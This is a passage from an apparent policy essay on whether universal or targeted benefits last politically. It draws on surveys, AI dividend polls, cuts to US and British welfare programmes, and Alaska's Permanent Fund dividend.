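Korpi and Palme's theory assumes that middle earners support benefits they receive and turn against benefits they only pay for. Surveys can show whether people think this way, which national budgets can't.

### Where middle earners stand

*It's the middle that matters?* (Laenen, Roosma and Achterberg, 2025) draws on answers from 38,397 people in 20 countries to the European Social Survey in 2016 and 2017. Interviewers asked about two drastic reforms. One would provide benefits and services "only for people with the lowest incomes" and leave everyone else to look after themselves. The other was a basic income, a monthly payment to everyone that would cover essential living costs, replace many other benefits and be funded by taxes.

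The researchers divided people by household income into low earners (the bottom 30 per cent), middle earners (the next 40) and high earners (the top 30). They then estimated how much support differed between these groups, after adjusting for age, education, work and family.

| Reform | Low earners' support minus middle earners' | Middle earners' support minus high earners' |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefits only for the poor | 6.2 points | 3.8 points |
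| Basic income | 4.2 points | 4.6 points |

Middle earners were closer to the rich than to the poor on means-testing, as the theory predicts, and about halfway between them on basic income. Laenen and colleagues take the first result as confirmation that the middle and the rich unite against means-testing. But the two groups' views differed significantly, so they don't quite form a "support coalition" by the researchers' own definition, which requires no significant difference. The gaps were also small, with only ten points between low and high earners on means-testing, so income divides people less than the theory suggests.

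Middle earners were much closer to low earners than to high earners on whether governments should reduce income differences at all, scoring 0.07 below low earners and 0.25 above high earners on a five-point scale. They seem to support reducing income differences, but many dislike doing it through benefits they could never receive. When benefits go to everyone, middle earners' views are no longer closer to those of high earners, but they aren't closer to those of low earners either.

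Both questions may exaggerate the opposition to an AI scheme. Limiting all benefits to the poor would abolish pensions and insurance that middle earners already have. Someone could reject that but accept an AI fund that paid only poor people, since the fund would not take away anyone's existing benefits. The basic income also came with taxes and the loss of other benefits, which a dividend from company shares might avoid.

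If existing programmes shape what people want, middle earners' views should depend on how narrowly their own country targets its benefits. Laenen and colleagues found no sign of this. However, twenty countries may be too few to reveal such an effect, and the reforms were hypothetical. A better test would track the same people's views through a real reform.

### Poland's child benefit

Poland made such a change in April 2016. Its family allowances had been income-tested, but the government began paying 500 zloty a month, then about €115, for every child after a family's first, whatever the family earned. It paid for the first child only if the family's income was below a limit.

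Roost and Gassmann (2024), in *The Political Economy of Targeting*, followed individuals in a long-running Polish survey to see whether the new benefit changed their views. Recipients did not become more supportive of redistribution, and their preferences on taxes and parties stayed similar to those of non-recipients.

Parents whose income disqualified them did turn against the governing party, and they wanted other income groups to bear more of the tax burden. They were close enough to qualifying to notice that they had missed out. A near-universal programme can therefore annoy the people just outside it without making recipients support redistribution. In July 2019, three months before the next election, the government removed the income limit and paid the benefit for every child.

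Gromadzki, Salach and Brzezinski (2022) found a larger political effect from the same benefit in *When Populists Deliver on Their Promises*, which compared municipalities that received different amounts of the money. They estimate that the governing party, Law and Justice, would have lost its parliamentary majority in 2019 without the payments, and attribute at least part of the effect to voters returning a favour.

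These findings are hard to reconcile completely, since Roost and Gassmann saw no distinctive shift in recipients' politics. The municipal results could include votes from grandparents, shopkeepers and others who gained indirectly, or a survey of individuals might miss a small change that was still enough to decide seats. But people can thank a party for a payment without changing their opinion of redistribution. That gratitude helps the party that pays, but it might do little to protect the payment once another party takes over.

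The benefit has nevertheless outlasted Law and Justice's time in government, which ended in December 2023. Critics still make the usual complaint that it pays the rich. Notes from Poland (2025) reports an estimate that the richest fifth of households would receive 12.9 billion zloty from it that year, slightly more than the 12.6 billion going to the poorest fifth. The Polish case suggests that a broad benefit can survive without changing how people think about redistribution in general.

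### How people judge who deserves help

Self-interest cannot explain why many people support pensions for strangers but resent payments to unemployed neighbours. The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot offered an explanation in *Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000), which set out five criteria that people use when they judge whether someone deserves help:

- **Control.** Did they bring the problem on themselves?
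- **Attitude.** Are they grateful and cooperative?
- **Reciprocity.** Have they contributed, or will they later?
- **Identity.** Do they seem to be "one of us"?
- **Need.** How badly off are they?

In van Oorschot's Dutch data, people's control over their own need mattered most. He later found a common ranking across 23 European countries, where people were most concerned about the old, then sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants. Need alone would not produce that order, since many pensioners are better off than many immigrants.

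A bookkeeper who loses a job to software after 25 years does well on these criteria. The bookkeeper didn't cause the layoff, has paid taxes for decades and reminds many voters of themselves. Someone who has never had steady work may be much poorer, but voters are more likely to suspect that this person could have avoided poverty or hasn't contributed enough. So voters could have more sympathy for a fund that targets people harmed by AI than for one that targets poverty.

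That sympathy might not last. In the first year people would blame the software, but after five years they might ask why the bookkeeper hadn't found other work. If AI had left few jobs for anyone, they would have less reason to ask.

A universal dividend avoids most of these judgements because nobody has to ask for help. Critics still object that rich people don't need the money and that some recipients won't work. Supporters can answer that AI was built from everyone's knowledge.

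### An inheritance for everyone, or for the poor?

The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust tested that argument in 2026 in a Global Dialogue, an online survey and discussion with 1,041 people in 64 countries. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 per cent were under 35. The results do not represent the population of the world or of any one country.

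When asked why people should share in AI's benefits, 46 per cent of respondents said because AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 per cent chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13 per cent said companies owed people for using their data. Compensation for lost jobs was the most common answer in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50 per cent, and narrowly the most common in Europe.

If AI is a common inheritance, equal shares seem to follow, yet in the same survey 55 per cent would favour a smaller group in need when money is short. This doesn't show that individuals were inconsistent. The percentages for the common inheritance view and for favouring those in need add up to 101, so the two groups could barely overlap. Someone could also believe that everyone has a claim and that those in greatest need should go first when there isn't enough for all. A real AI windfall might be large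 enough to make that choice less pressing.

Participants who favoured targeting were also more concerned with poverty than with harm from AI. When choosing which regions a fund should serve first, 64 per cent picked the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty. Targeting of this kind differs from a scheme for displaced workers and would leave out most people in rich countries.

Two other answers conflict more directly. If AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent would want free public services for their community and only 10 per cent would want cash. But 67 per cent thought a global AI fund should send cash directly to people, and only 9 per cent wanted it to pay for government grants or better services. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24 per cent must have chosen services in the first and cash in the second.

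The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Fifty-six per cent of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and corruption was the most frequent worry about an AI fund. But the questions also differed in who would provide the money. A community can spend money on its own schools and clinics, while a global fund would have to go through someone else's. People who expect officials to divert the money may see cash as the promise most likely to be kept.

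### What American polls offered people

Polls in the United States can put either universal or targeted sharing ahead, depending on the options offered. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey in which about a thousand adults selected every policy they would ask politicians to adopt. A tax on AI that paid a dividend to all Americans came first with 39.9 per cent, followed by retraining with 37.3 per cent and easier access to unemployment benefits with 36.3 per cent. These differences are too small to show a clear preference.

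The progressive polling group Data for Progress asked voters in July about a tax on AI companies and varied what the money would pay for. Support was 74 per cent for training displaced workers, 74 per cent for creating jobs, 70 per cent for more unemployment insurance and 59 per cent for a basic income. The universal payment had a majority but was the least popular of the four. This ranking fits van Oorschot's criteria, since the other three options help people who have lost work or are willing to work.

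Cash was more popular in another national survey, reported in Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit, and almost every group's first choice was a cash payment from a tax on AI profits. The youngest adults preferred options such as public ownership, shares and retraining.

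The largest of these surveys, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (August 2026), compared 79 policies. It comes from CSAIP, a group that studies how to share AI's gains. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it. Policies on jobs and training were significantly more popular than income support, taxes or public ownership.

Blue Rose Research, which did the polling for CSAIP, also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where machines do nearly all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most popular answer on ownership was an equal share for every citizen. Yet respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. In the Global Dialogue, too, 52 per cent chose a society of guaranteed jobs, while 39 per cent chose one of guaranteed income.

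A jobs guarantee is hard to classify as universal or targeted. Anyone could use it, but it would pay only people who took one of its jobs. Many respondents may care less about how many people a scheme covers than about whether recipients must do something in return.

Some poll questions that seem to favour targeting did not include a universal option. Gizmodo describes a Blue Rose poll in which nearly 60 per cent chose "help for American workers who lose their jobs to AI". The only other option was to give tech companies incentives to keep innovating, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. The result shows sympathy for workers, but not whether people would rather help those workers or pay everyone.

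### Half the shares, for an unnamed public

The poll that drew the most attention in July was about Senator Sanders's plan. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, as Sanders was introducing the bill. It asked them about legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Half read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and the other half saw Sanders's name.

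In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), support for the idea was 69 per cent without Sanders's name and 64 per cent with it. Among Republicans, the name reduced support from 59 to 48 per cent. Respondents could not answer "don't know", so people who had never considered the idea still had to take a side. Only 21 per cent strongly supported the version without Sanders's name.

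The poll question did not say who would benefit or mention a payment, although Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reported the result alongside Sanders's estimate of the yearly payout. Someone could have said yes while imagining a dividend, better hospitals, help for laid-off workers or a smaller fortune for the companies' owners. The poll is evidence that many Americans like the idea of taking a share, but it provides almost no evidence of how they want that share divided.

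The phrase "owned by the American public" probably helped too. In August 2025, before the proposal existed, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) found much less support for the government owning a large part of a private company. That question wasn't about AI, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But opponents of a public fund would have good reason to call it government ownership.

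### Nobody has anything to lose yet

Even a well-worded poll about a proposed benefit is weak evidence of how people would defend it once they had it. Defending a benefit means changing a vote, giving money or spending an evening at a meeting, which is much more effort than answering a pollster. People also tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, which psychologists call loss aversion. A respondent who is lukewarm about a $1,000 dividend today might be furious if Congress stopped it after ten years.

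The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, became more popular while Republicans were trying to repeal it. In polling by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, 43 per cent of Americans viewed the law favourably in November 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidency after promising to repeal it. By August 2017, after the attempt in Congress had failed, the figure was 52 per cent. Millions of people had insurance through the law by then, and the threat of repeal had become real.

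The European survey contains a hint of the same thing. Parents with children at home were less likely than other people to support either means-testing or basic income. Laenen and colleagues mention that these parents may have feared losing their child benefits. If so, people with benefits to lose were wary of both reforms, including a basic income that would have paid them every month.

Approval can also fall before a scheme begins. CSAIP found that 61 of its 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents after respondents had read a sentence or two against them, but months of advertising would be a harder test. Existing shareholders would have a clear reason to pay for advertising against an AI fund, because they would know from the start what they stood to lose. The public would not yet have a payment to defend.

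Asking recipients what they had done to protect the money would be a better measure, as in the survey behind Campbell's work on Social Security. Pollsters can't ask this about an AI dividend until somebody has received one.

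## Which programmes have governments actually cut?

Countries with large welfare budgets can still cut them, as Finland did. A more direct test of durability is therefore to look at governments that wanted to make cuts and see which programmes they managed to cut.

In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson examined which programmes the governments of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut. Both governments took office hostile to the welfare state. Pierson compared five policy areas in each country and rated how much each government had managed to cut. He looked at changes in the rules as well as spending, because some cuts take years to have an effect.

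| Policy area | Success in cutting, Britain | Success in cutting, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age pensions | High | Low |
| Housing | High | High |
| Income support | Low | Low |
| Health care | Low | Low to moderate |
| Sickness and disability | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |

Neither the British nor the US government shrank the welfare state much overall. Between 1978 and 1990, social spending fell from 24.1 to 23.0 per cent of national income in Britain, and federal social spending in the United States rose from 11.2 to 11.3 per cent.

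Whether a programme was universal or targeted did not predict how it fared. Unemployment insurance covers workers whatever their income, yet it was the weakest part of income support in both Britain and the United States. Thatcher's government had changed the British scheme at least 17 times by 1988, nearly always to claimants' disadvantage. In the United States, the share of unemployed people drawing benefits fell from 50 per cent in 1980 to 32 per cent in 1988. People in secure jobs did not expect to need the money, and the unemployed were hard to organise because people left the group when they found work.

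Food stamps, by contrast, recovered after Congress cut them in 1981 and 1982. Congress made them more generous every year from 1985 to 1990, by which time the average benefit was over 10 per cent higher in real terms than a decade earlier. Cash welfare for poor families did much worse.

Pierson gives several reasons why conservatives did not cut only programmes for the poor. They objected most to paying benefits to the middle class. Means-tested benefits were already so low that further cuts saved little, and tightening the means test discouraged people from working. Cutting benefits for the poor also made a government look unfair. Above all, universal programmes were more expensive, and they still are. In 2025 the United States spent 8.5 per cent of national income on Social Security and Medicare and 4.9 per cent on means-tested benefits, according to City Journal. A 10 per cent cut to Social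 Security and Medicare would therefore save nearly twice as much as the same cut to means-tested benefits.

### Cuts that people notice

Reagan's officials learned from disability insurance how much opposition a visible cut could provoke. They began reviewing recipients in 1981 and had removed nearly 500,000 by 1984. More than 200,000 won their benefits back on appeal, newspapers reported suicides, and 28 states stopped carrying out the reviews. The House then voted 410 to 1, and the Senate 96 to 0, to restrain the administration.

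Social Security shows how a government can cut a programme more successfully by phasing in the cut slowly. The 1981 plan to cut pensions for early retirees, which would have taken effect almost at once, collapsed under protest. Two years later Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the change applies in full only to people who turned 62 in 2022 or later. Greenstein estimates that this cuts their monthly pensions by up to 14 per cent. Social Security is the most famous universal programme to have survived, but it therefore fails the test of value for younger generations, who were mostly too young to object when Congress made the change.

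*Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years* (Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer, 2019) reports that studies disagree on whether voters punish governments for cutting welfare. There is better evidence that politicians behave as if voters will punish them. Fear of punishment may be enough to protect a benefit, but it also gives politicians a reason to hide cuts, spread them thinly or compensate the people most likely to complain.

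*Was Pierson right?* objects that Pierson judged both governments by what happened while they were in office, without estimating what would have happened under a different government. Spending figures can also conceal cuts. If a government lowers unemployment benefit by a fifth while the number of claimants rises by a quarter, it spends the same amount. Allan and Scruggs (2004), in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies*, avoided this problem by measuring unemployment and sickness benefits as a share of past pay, in 18 countries from 1975 to 1999. They found considerably more retrenchment than other international studies of the time. Both benefits were cut even though they are broad insurance programmes.

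### Social insurance against poor relief

The best evidence that universal programmes last longer comes from Kenneth Nelson, a Swedish welfare researcher. Nelson (2007), in *Universalism versus targeting*, compared social insurance with means-tested minimum incomes in 18 countries between 1990 and 2002, using the benefit levels that each country's rules produced. Social insurance was more likely to survive a period of cuts intact. Nelson (2004), in *The Formation of Minimum Income Protection*, had earlier found that means-tested benefits seemed more vulnerable, particularly in Germany and Sweden.

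This is a wider sample than Pierson's two countries, so it should count for more on the general question. But social insurance differs from poor relief in more than breadth, since workers usually earn it through contributions and it often rises with past pay. The result could equally support the view that earned rights last longer, and it is weak evidence about a flat payment that nobody has contributed to. Nelson also found that the weakness of means-tested benefits was related to how a country organised its social insurance, so that weakness is not simply built into means-testing.

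American spending seems to contradict Nelson. Greenstein compared spending in 1979 and 2019, both peak years of an economic boom, on targeted programmes and on three universal ones: Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance. After adjusting for inflation and population growth, spending on the targeted programmes grew by 3.39 per cent a year, or 280 per cent over the 40 years. Spending on the universal ones grew by 2.36 per cent a year, or 154 per cent overall. The comparison covers only mandatory spending, which continues without an annual vote.

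Much of the targeted growth was in health care. Federal spending on Medicaid and its companion programme for children rose from $41.7 billion to $428 billion in 2019 dollars. Some of that increase came from higher medical prices and so isn't evidence of political strength. But Medicaid also grew faster than Medicare, which is universal and was subject to the same rising prices. The number of people on food stamps nearly tripled while the population grew by 43 per cent.

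Real spending on cash welfare fell by 78 per cent between 1993 and 2016. For every 100 poor families with children, 82 received it in 1979 and 23 in 2019. This largely reconciles the two researchers' findings, since Nelson studied cash for people with little other income, the kind of targeted programme that did worst in America too. Health insurance and food aid for poor people did not follow the same pattern.

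Greenstein found that stronger programmes also tend to reward work, serve old people or children, and receive all their money from the federal government under national rules. Congress does not have to approve their budgets each year. Programmes that do need annual approval, excluding defence and veterans' health care, grew by just 1.8 per cent over the 40 years, after adjusting for inflation and population growth. Fixed grants to the states did worse. Of 13 large ones for housing, health and social services, 12 shrank between 2000 and 2017.

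These features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Cash welfare goes to very poor people, many without jobs, through state governments that receive a fixed grant. Any of these might explain its decline, and one country has too few programmes for us to tell which matters most.

### A child benefit that lasted a year

In March 2021 Congress turned the Child Tax Credit into something close to a universal child benefit. It raised the credit from $2,000 to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older children, and for the first time paid the full amount to parents who earned nothing. Only well-off families received less than the full increase. Between July and December the government sent half the money in monthly payments, which reached the families of about 61 million children.

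The law covered a single year. In November the House voted to extend it for another year, but the Senate was split 50–50, and the payments stopped after Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, refused to support the bill. He objected to its cost and to paying parents who did not work.

In 2021 the expanded US child tax credit provided $6,600 to a couple earning $120,000 with children aged three and eight, and the same amount to a single mother with no earnings and children of the same ages. In 2022, after the expansion expired, the couple received $4,000 and the mother received nothing. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure, rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, although the end of other pandemic aid contributed to the rise.

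This case counts against the view that programmes gain defenders by reaching many people. Tens of millions of parents had seen the money arrive in their bank accounts, but no movement saved the programme. Six months may have been too short to make parents politically active, since Social Security took decades to do that for older people. Many parents also probably regarded the payments as pandemic relief that would end anyway.

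Some benefits with an expiry date do become permanent. In 2009 Congress temporarily expanded the same credit, along with a wage supplement for low-paid workers and a tax credit for college costs. Supporters kept these expansions from expiring and made them permanent in 2015 by trading votes on a larger tax bill. Greenstein notes that no other social programme expansion in the 2009 stimulus law became permanent. The three that lasted went to people with earnings or college bills. The 2025 tax law raised the ordinary Child Tax Credit to $2,200 and linked it to prices, but still denied the full amount to the poorest families.

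### Medicaid in 2017 and 2025

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended Medicaid to adults with incomes up to about 138 per cent of the poverty line, in states that agreed to take part. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, projected that the repeal bill the House passed in May 2017 would leave 14 million fewer people on Medicaid by 2026.

The repeal attempt failed in the Senate that July, by 49 votes to 51, with three Republicans voting against their party. Greenstein regards the threat to Medicaid as a key reason for the failure. The last version of the bill left the Medicaid expansion alone because Republican leaders could not find enough votes to cut it, but some senators feared that the cuts would return in negotiations with the House. Although Medicaid is means-tested, by 2019 two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that they, a relative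 or a friend had been on it at some point, which gave it a constituency something like that of a universal programme.

Eight years later, that public did not stop Congress from cutting Medicaid. The tax and spending law of July 2025 passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to reduce federal spending on Medicaid by about $900 billion over ten years, and its Medicaid provisions to leave about 7.5 million more people uninsured by 2034. The office also expected the law to save about $187 billion on food stamps.

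The 2025 law kept the expansion, but it requires many of the adults covered to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, and it makes states check their eligibility every six months instead of once a year. A work requirement can reduce coverage just as a direct cut would. When Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, about 18,000 people lost their insurance before a judge stopped it, and researchers found no increase in employment.

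Pierson's account of how governments get away with cuts fits this law well. The law separated adults who might be able to work from the children, disabled people and pensioners whom voters are keener to protect. It gave most states until January 2027 to introduce the work rule, so the losses would come after the 2026 congressional elections. Its rural health fund reduced opposition from senators from rural states.

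The federal government had always paid the whole food stamp benefit, one of the protections on Greenstein's list. From October 2027, states that make too many payment errors must cover up to 15 per cent of it, which gives them a reason to discourage applications or leave the programme. Pierson calls a change that makes later cuts easier, as this one does, systemic retrenchment. That effect may matter more than the immediate savings.

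These cuts did not require the public to turn against the poor. In a recent poll cited by City Journal, 62 per cent of Americans said the government spends too little on assistance for the poor, and 13 per cent said it spends too much.

### Two British benefits

Britain began paying older people a winter fuel payment in 1997. By 2024 it was worth £200 a year to most pensioner households and £300 to those with someone aged 80 or over. That July, within weeks of taking office, the new Labour government limited it to pensioners on means-tested benefits. The number of recipients in England and Wales was due to fall from 10.8 million to 1.5 million. The main qualifying benefit was Pension Credit, which about a third of those entitled to it did not claim, so many of the poorest pensioners also stood to lose the payment.

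Pensioners' charities, trade unions and many Labour MPs protested, and the party did badly in the local elections of May 2025. In June the government restored the payment for everyone over pension age and said it would recover the money through the tax system from those with incomes above £35,000. About nine million people benefited, and the Treasury kept less than a third of its original saving.

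Child benefit, which had been universal since the late 1970s, took the opposite path. Thatcher's ministers considered means-testing or taxing it in 1985, but Pierson recounts that Thatcher feared the reaction of middle-class parents and her own MPs. Instead the government raised it by less than inflation in 1985 and froze it from 1988 to 1990. Between 1979 and 1989 it lost nearly 14 per cent of its real value, while tax allowances for adults rose by 25 per cent.

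In January 2013 the coalition government that had closed the Child Trust Fund took child benefit away from high earners. A parent lost part of it once their income passed £50,000 and all of it at £60,000. The rule applied to each parent's income separately, so a couple earning £49,000 each kept the full benefit while a single parent on £60,000 lost it all. Newspapers ridiculed this, but the policy survived. The £50,000 limit stayed the same for 11 years while prices rose by more than a third, so it came to affect families who would not have been considered rich in 2013. The government raised the limit to £60,000 in 2024, and Labour kept the policy.

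Pensioners won where parents lost partly because the winter fuel cut affected a much larger share of recipients. It took the payment from six in every seven, including people living on little more than the state pension. The child benefit charge at first affected roughly one family in seven, all with at least one well-paid parent, so most families had no reason to join a protest. Even so, the two benefits now have much the same design, in which most people keep the payment and the government claws it back from those with high incomes.

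The standard winter fuel payment has also been frozen at £200 since 2000. Inflation has since cut its purchasing power by nearly half, without forcing any government to retreat.

| Programme and event | Existence | Coverage | Value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Child Tax Credit expansion, end of 2021 | Failed, though the older credit remained | Failed for parents with no earnings | Failed, down by $1,000–1,600 a child | Failed, earnings rule returned |
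| Medicaid expansion, 2017 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Medicaid expansion, 2025 law | Passed | Expected to fail | Mostly passed | Failed, work rule and more frequent checks |
| US food stamps, 2025 law | Passed | Failed for some adults | Weakened, with limits on future increases | Failed, work rule widened |
| British winter fuel payment, 2024–25 | Passed | Failed, then mostly restored | Failing slowly since 2000 | Claim for another benefit added, then dropped |
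| British child benefit since 2013 | Passed | Failed for high earners | Failed during long freezes | Tax charge for high earners |

### What the survivors had

Of these six programmes, only the Child Tax Credit expansion, the youngest, was repealed outright or expired. But age protects a programme less than this suggests. Medicaid was 60 years old when Congress cut it in 2025, and American cash welfare had lasted 61 years when Congress ended the guarantee in 1996. An old programme probably has an advantage because people have arranged their lives around it, but that advantage disappears if its beneficiaries are few or unpopular.

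The legal default may matter more. In 2021 the expanded Child Tax Credit needed a new law to continue, so a single senator could end it by withholding support. In 2017 opponents of Medicaid needed a new law to cut it, so three senators could save it by voting no. The Senate was almost evenly split both times. A payment that Congress must renew needs a majority every time, while a permanent one needs only enough supporters to block repeal. The dividend in Senator Sanders's bill would be in the weaker position because Congress would have to renew it.

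Organised defenders of benefits have stopped some visible cuts, helped by losses they could show on television. They have usually failed to stop freezes. It is hard to organise a march against a threshold that stays the same, even when the freeze costs people more than an open cut would. Indexing a benefit, and any income limit attached to it, prevents later governments from cutting it through a freeze unless they are willing to change the rule publicly.

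Ideas about who deserves help explain much of the remaining variation. Pensioners got their fuel money back. Manchin objected to giving the child payments to parents without jobs, and the 2025 Medicaid rule singled out adults who might be able to work. High-earning parents lost child benefit because few voters thought they needed it. A universal dividend would include the jobless and the rich, the two groups politicians find easiest to drop, so its supporters would have to defend paying both.

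### The programmes that never passed

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because researchers can study cuts only in programmes that exist. Suppose politicians consider ten universal schemes and ten targeted ones, and political support in each group runs from 1 to 10. Universal schemes cost more, so they become law only with support of at least 8, while targeted schemes need at least 5. A recession then ends every programme with support below 7.

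In this example, being universal did not help programmes survive, since any two with equal support had the same outcome. All three universal programmes survive, along with four of the six targeted ones. A researcher would report survival rates of 100 and 67 per cent and might wrongly conclude that universal programmes last longer. The universal rate is higher because seven universal schemes with weaker support never became law. Of the schemes originally proposed, four targeted and three universal ones are still running.

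The bias can also run the other way. Pierson points out that the weakness of means-tested programmes already shows in their size. If legislators keep a benefit for the poor minimal from the start, later governments have little to cut, and the benefit appears to have survived. The example also leaves out the possibility that a universal scheme gains supporters once people start receiving it.

Congress made the Child Tax Credit expansion temporary partly because a permanent one would have cost more than a trillion dollars over ten years, and too few members would vote for that. The one-year expiry date helped end the payments, but it also reflected how little support they had from the start. A permanent version might have survived, or it might never have passed. Lists of cuts also omit benefits that nobody ever received, such as the Medicare dental cover that the House left out of its 2021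 bill.

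## What happened to dividends paid from resource wealth

Dividends from oil and minerals are the closest precedents for an AI dividend, because the money comes mostly from a windfall rather than from taxes on voters. Alaska has paid one every year since 1982. Iran, Mongolia and Bolivia have tried other versions. Norway's fund is far larger than Alaska's but pays citizens nothing directly.

### Alaska's promise

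In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Alaskans amended their state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the fund. The state can use this principal only for investments. Fund earnings go into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

The constitutional amendment that created Alaska's Permanent Fund does not mention a dividend. Legislators added the dividend later through ordinary laws. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped that people with a personal stake in the fund would stop politicians from raiding it.

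The legislature's first plan favored long-term residents. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* describes a 1980 law that would have given each adult $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since 1959 would have received about $1,050, and a recent arrival $50. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this denied newcomers equal protection of the law, and the legislature instead paid $1,000 to everyone who had lived in Alaska for six months. Long-term residents would have gained at newcomers' expense, much like a winning pair in the three-group illustration, if the Court had not intervened.

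From then on, a formula set the payment. The state adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21 per cent of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $20 billion, 21 per cent would be $4.2 billion, and half of that would give 630,000 people about $3,300 each.

The formula made the dividend rise with the fund's gains. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that it rose from $331 in 1984 to $1,964 in 2000 and $2,072 in 2015, with some sharp falls in between.

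Alaskans strongly defended the arrangement in September 1999, when the state held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. The question specified that dividends and protection against inflation would come first, but 83 per cent voted no, according to Must Read Alaska's *What voters advised lawmakers in 1999 when asked about using Permanent Fund*. The governor and most legislators had backed the plan. *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*, a Reuters report in the Deseret News, described it as a proposal to trim the dividend, and many voters evidently saw it that way.

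### The veto of 2016

Oil prices collapsed after 2014, leaving Alaska with a severe budget shortfall. In 2016 the legislature approved $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, so each person received $1,022. Overriding the veto would have required the votes of three-quarters of all legislators, and the legislature never voted on an override.

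A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the phrase "unless otherwise provided by law" had allowed the legislature to commit the fund's earnings to automatic dividends. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids setting aside revenue for a particular purpose, and the 1976 amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it like any other spending.

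Legislators had approved the money every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this legal question. The formula held for more than three decades because politicians chose to follow it. After one governor cut the payment and the court confirmed that this was legal, politicians began negotiating the dividend each year.

*Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill* (Bailey, 2018) reported that in May 2018 Alaska's legislature limited how much the state can take from the Permanent Fund each year but left the dividend formula unchanged. The limit was 5.25 per cent of the fund's average market value over five years, falling to 5 per cent from July 2021. According to a legal review by the Alaska Department of Law, the dividend and the government's other spending share this capped sum. Each extra dollar for dividends therefore leaves a dollar less for schools, police and roads.

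Alaska's dividend formula is still in state law, but legislators are free to ignore it (Brooks, 2025, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 payment was the smallest in the dividend's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

### A dividend against schools and hospitals

The 2026 budget shows how large the gap has become. Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the full formula payment, which the Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor’s Budget* (2026) put at about $3,650 a person. It would have cost $2.37 billion, nearly as much as the state's own spending on education and health combined. The budget was due to run a $150 million surplus with a $1,000 dividend, but would have had a $1.5 billion deficit with the full payment.

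Alaska's House voted for a dividend of about $1,500, but the Senate's figure of $1,000 became law, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). A separate energy relief payment brought the total to $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). That was about a third of what the formula would have paid, compared with half in 2016.

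The shortfall grew because the fund did well. Between 2016 and 2026, the formula payment rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,650, while the actual payment rose by less than $200. Time-inconsistency predicts this pattern. Indexing the benefit to the fund's earnings did not protect it once legislators could disregard the index.

Cutting the dividend also suits some Alaskans because it spares high earners a personal income tax, which the state does not have. A family of four received about $9,800 less in 2026 than it would have under the formula, as estimated in January. That loss is nearly 20 per cent of a $50,000 income but only 3 per cent of a $300,000 income. *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026), a column by a campaigner for larger dividends, quotes the Alaskan economist Matthew Berman calling the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Keithley argues that the cut costs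 80 per cent of Alaskan families more than other ways of raising the money would.

If that is right, most voters are tolerating a policy that is worse for them, perhaps because they see a new tax as taking their own money and a smaller dividend as a less generous gift. They may also care about schools, or doubt that a larger dividend would last.

Politicians still give some thought to recipients. Brooks observed in 2025 that, since 2020, legislators had approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, and the 2026 payment continued the pattern. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, an election year with high oil prices, and $1,312 the year after.

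No Alaska legislature has ever cut the dividend to zero. Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending it with a final payment of $10,000 to each person (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That would equal ten years of dividends at $1,000 but less than three years at the formula rate, so whether a person considers it a fair price depends on which amount they still believe the state will pay. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the election and wants to amend the constitution's rules on the fund. Keithley (2026) argues in *The fiscal amendment* that any amendment should protect the dividend as well as the government's revenue.

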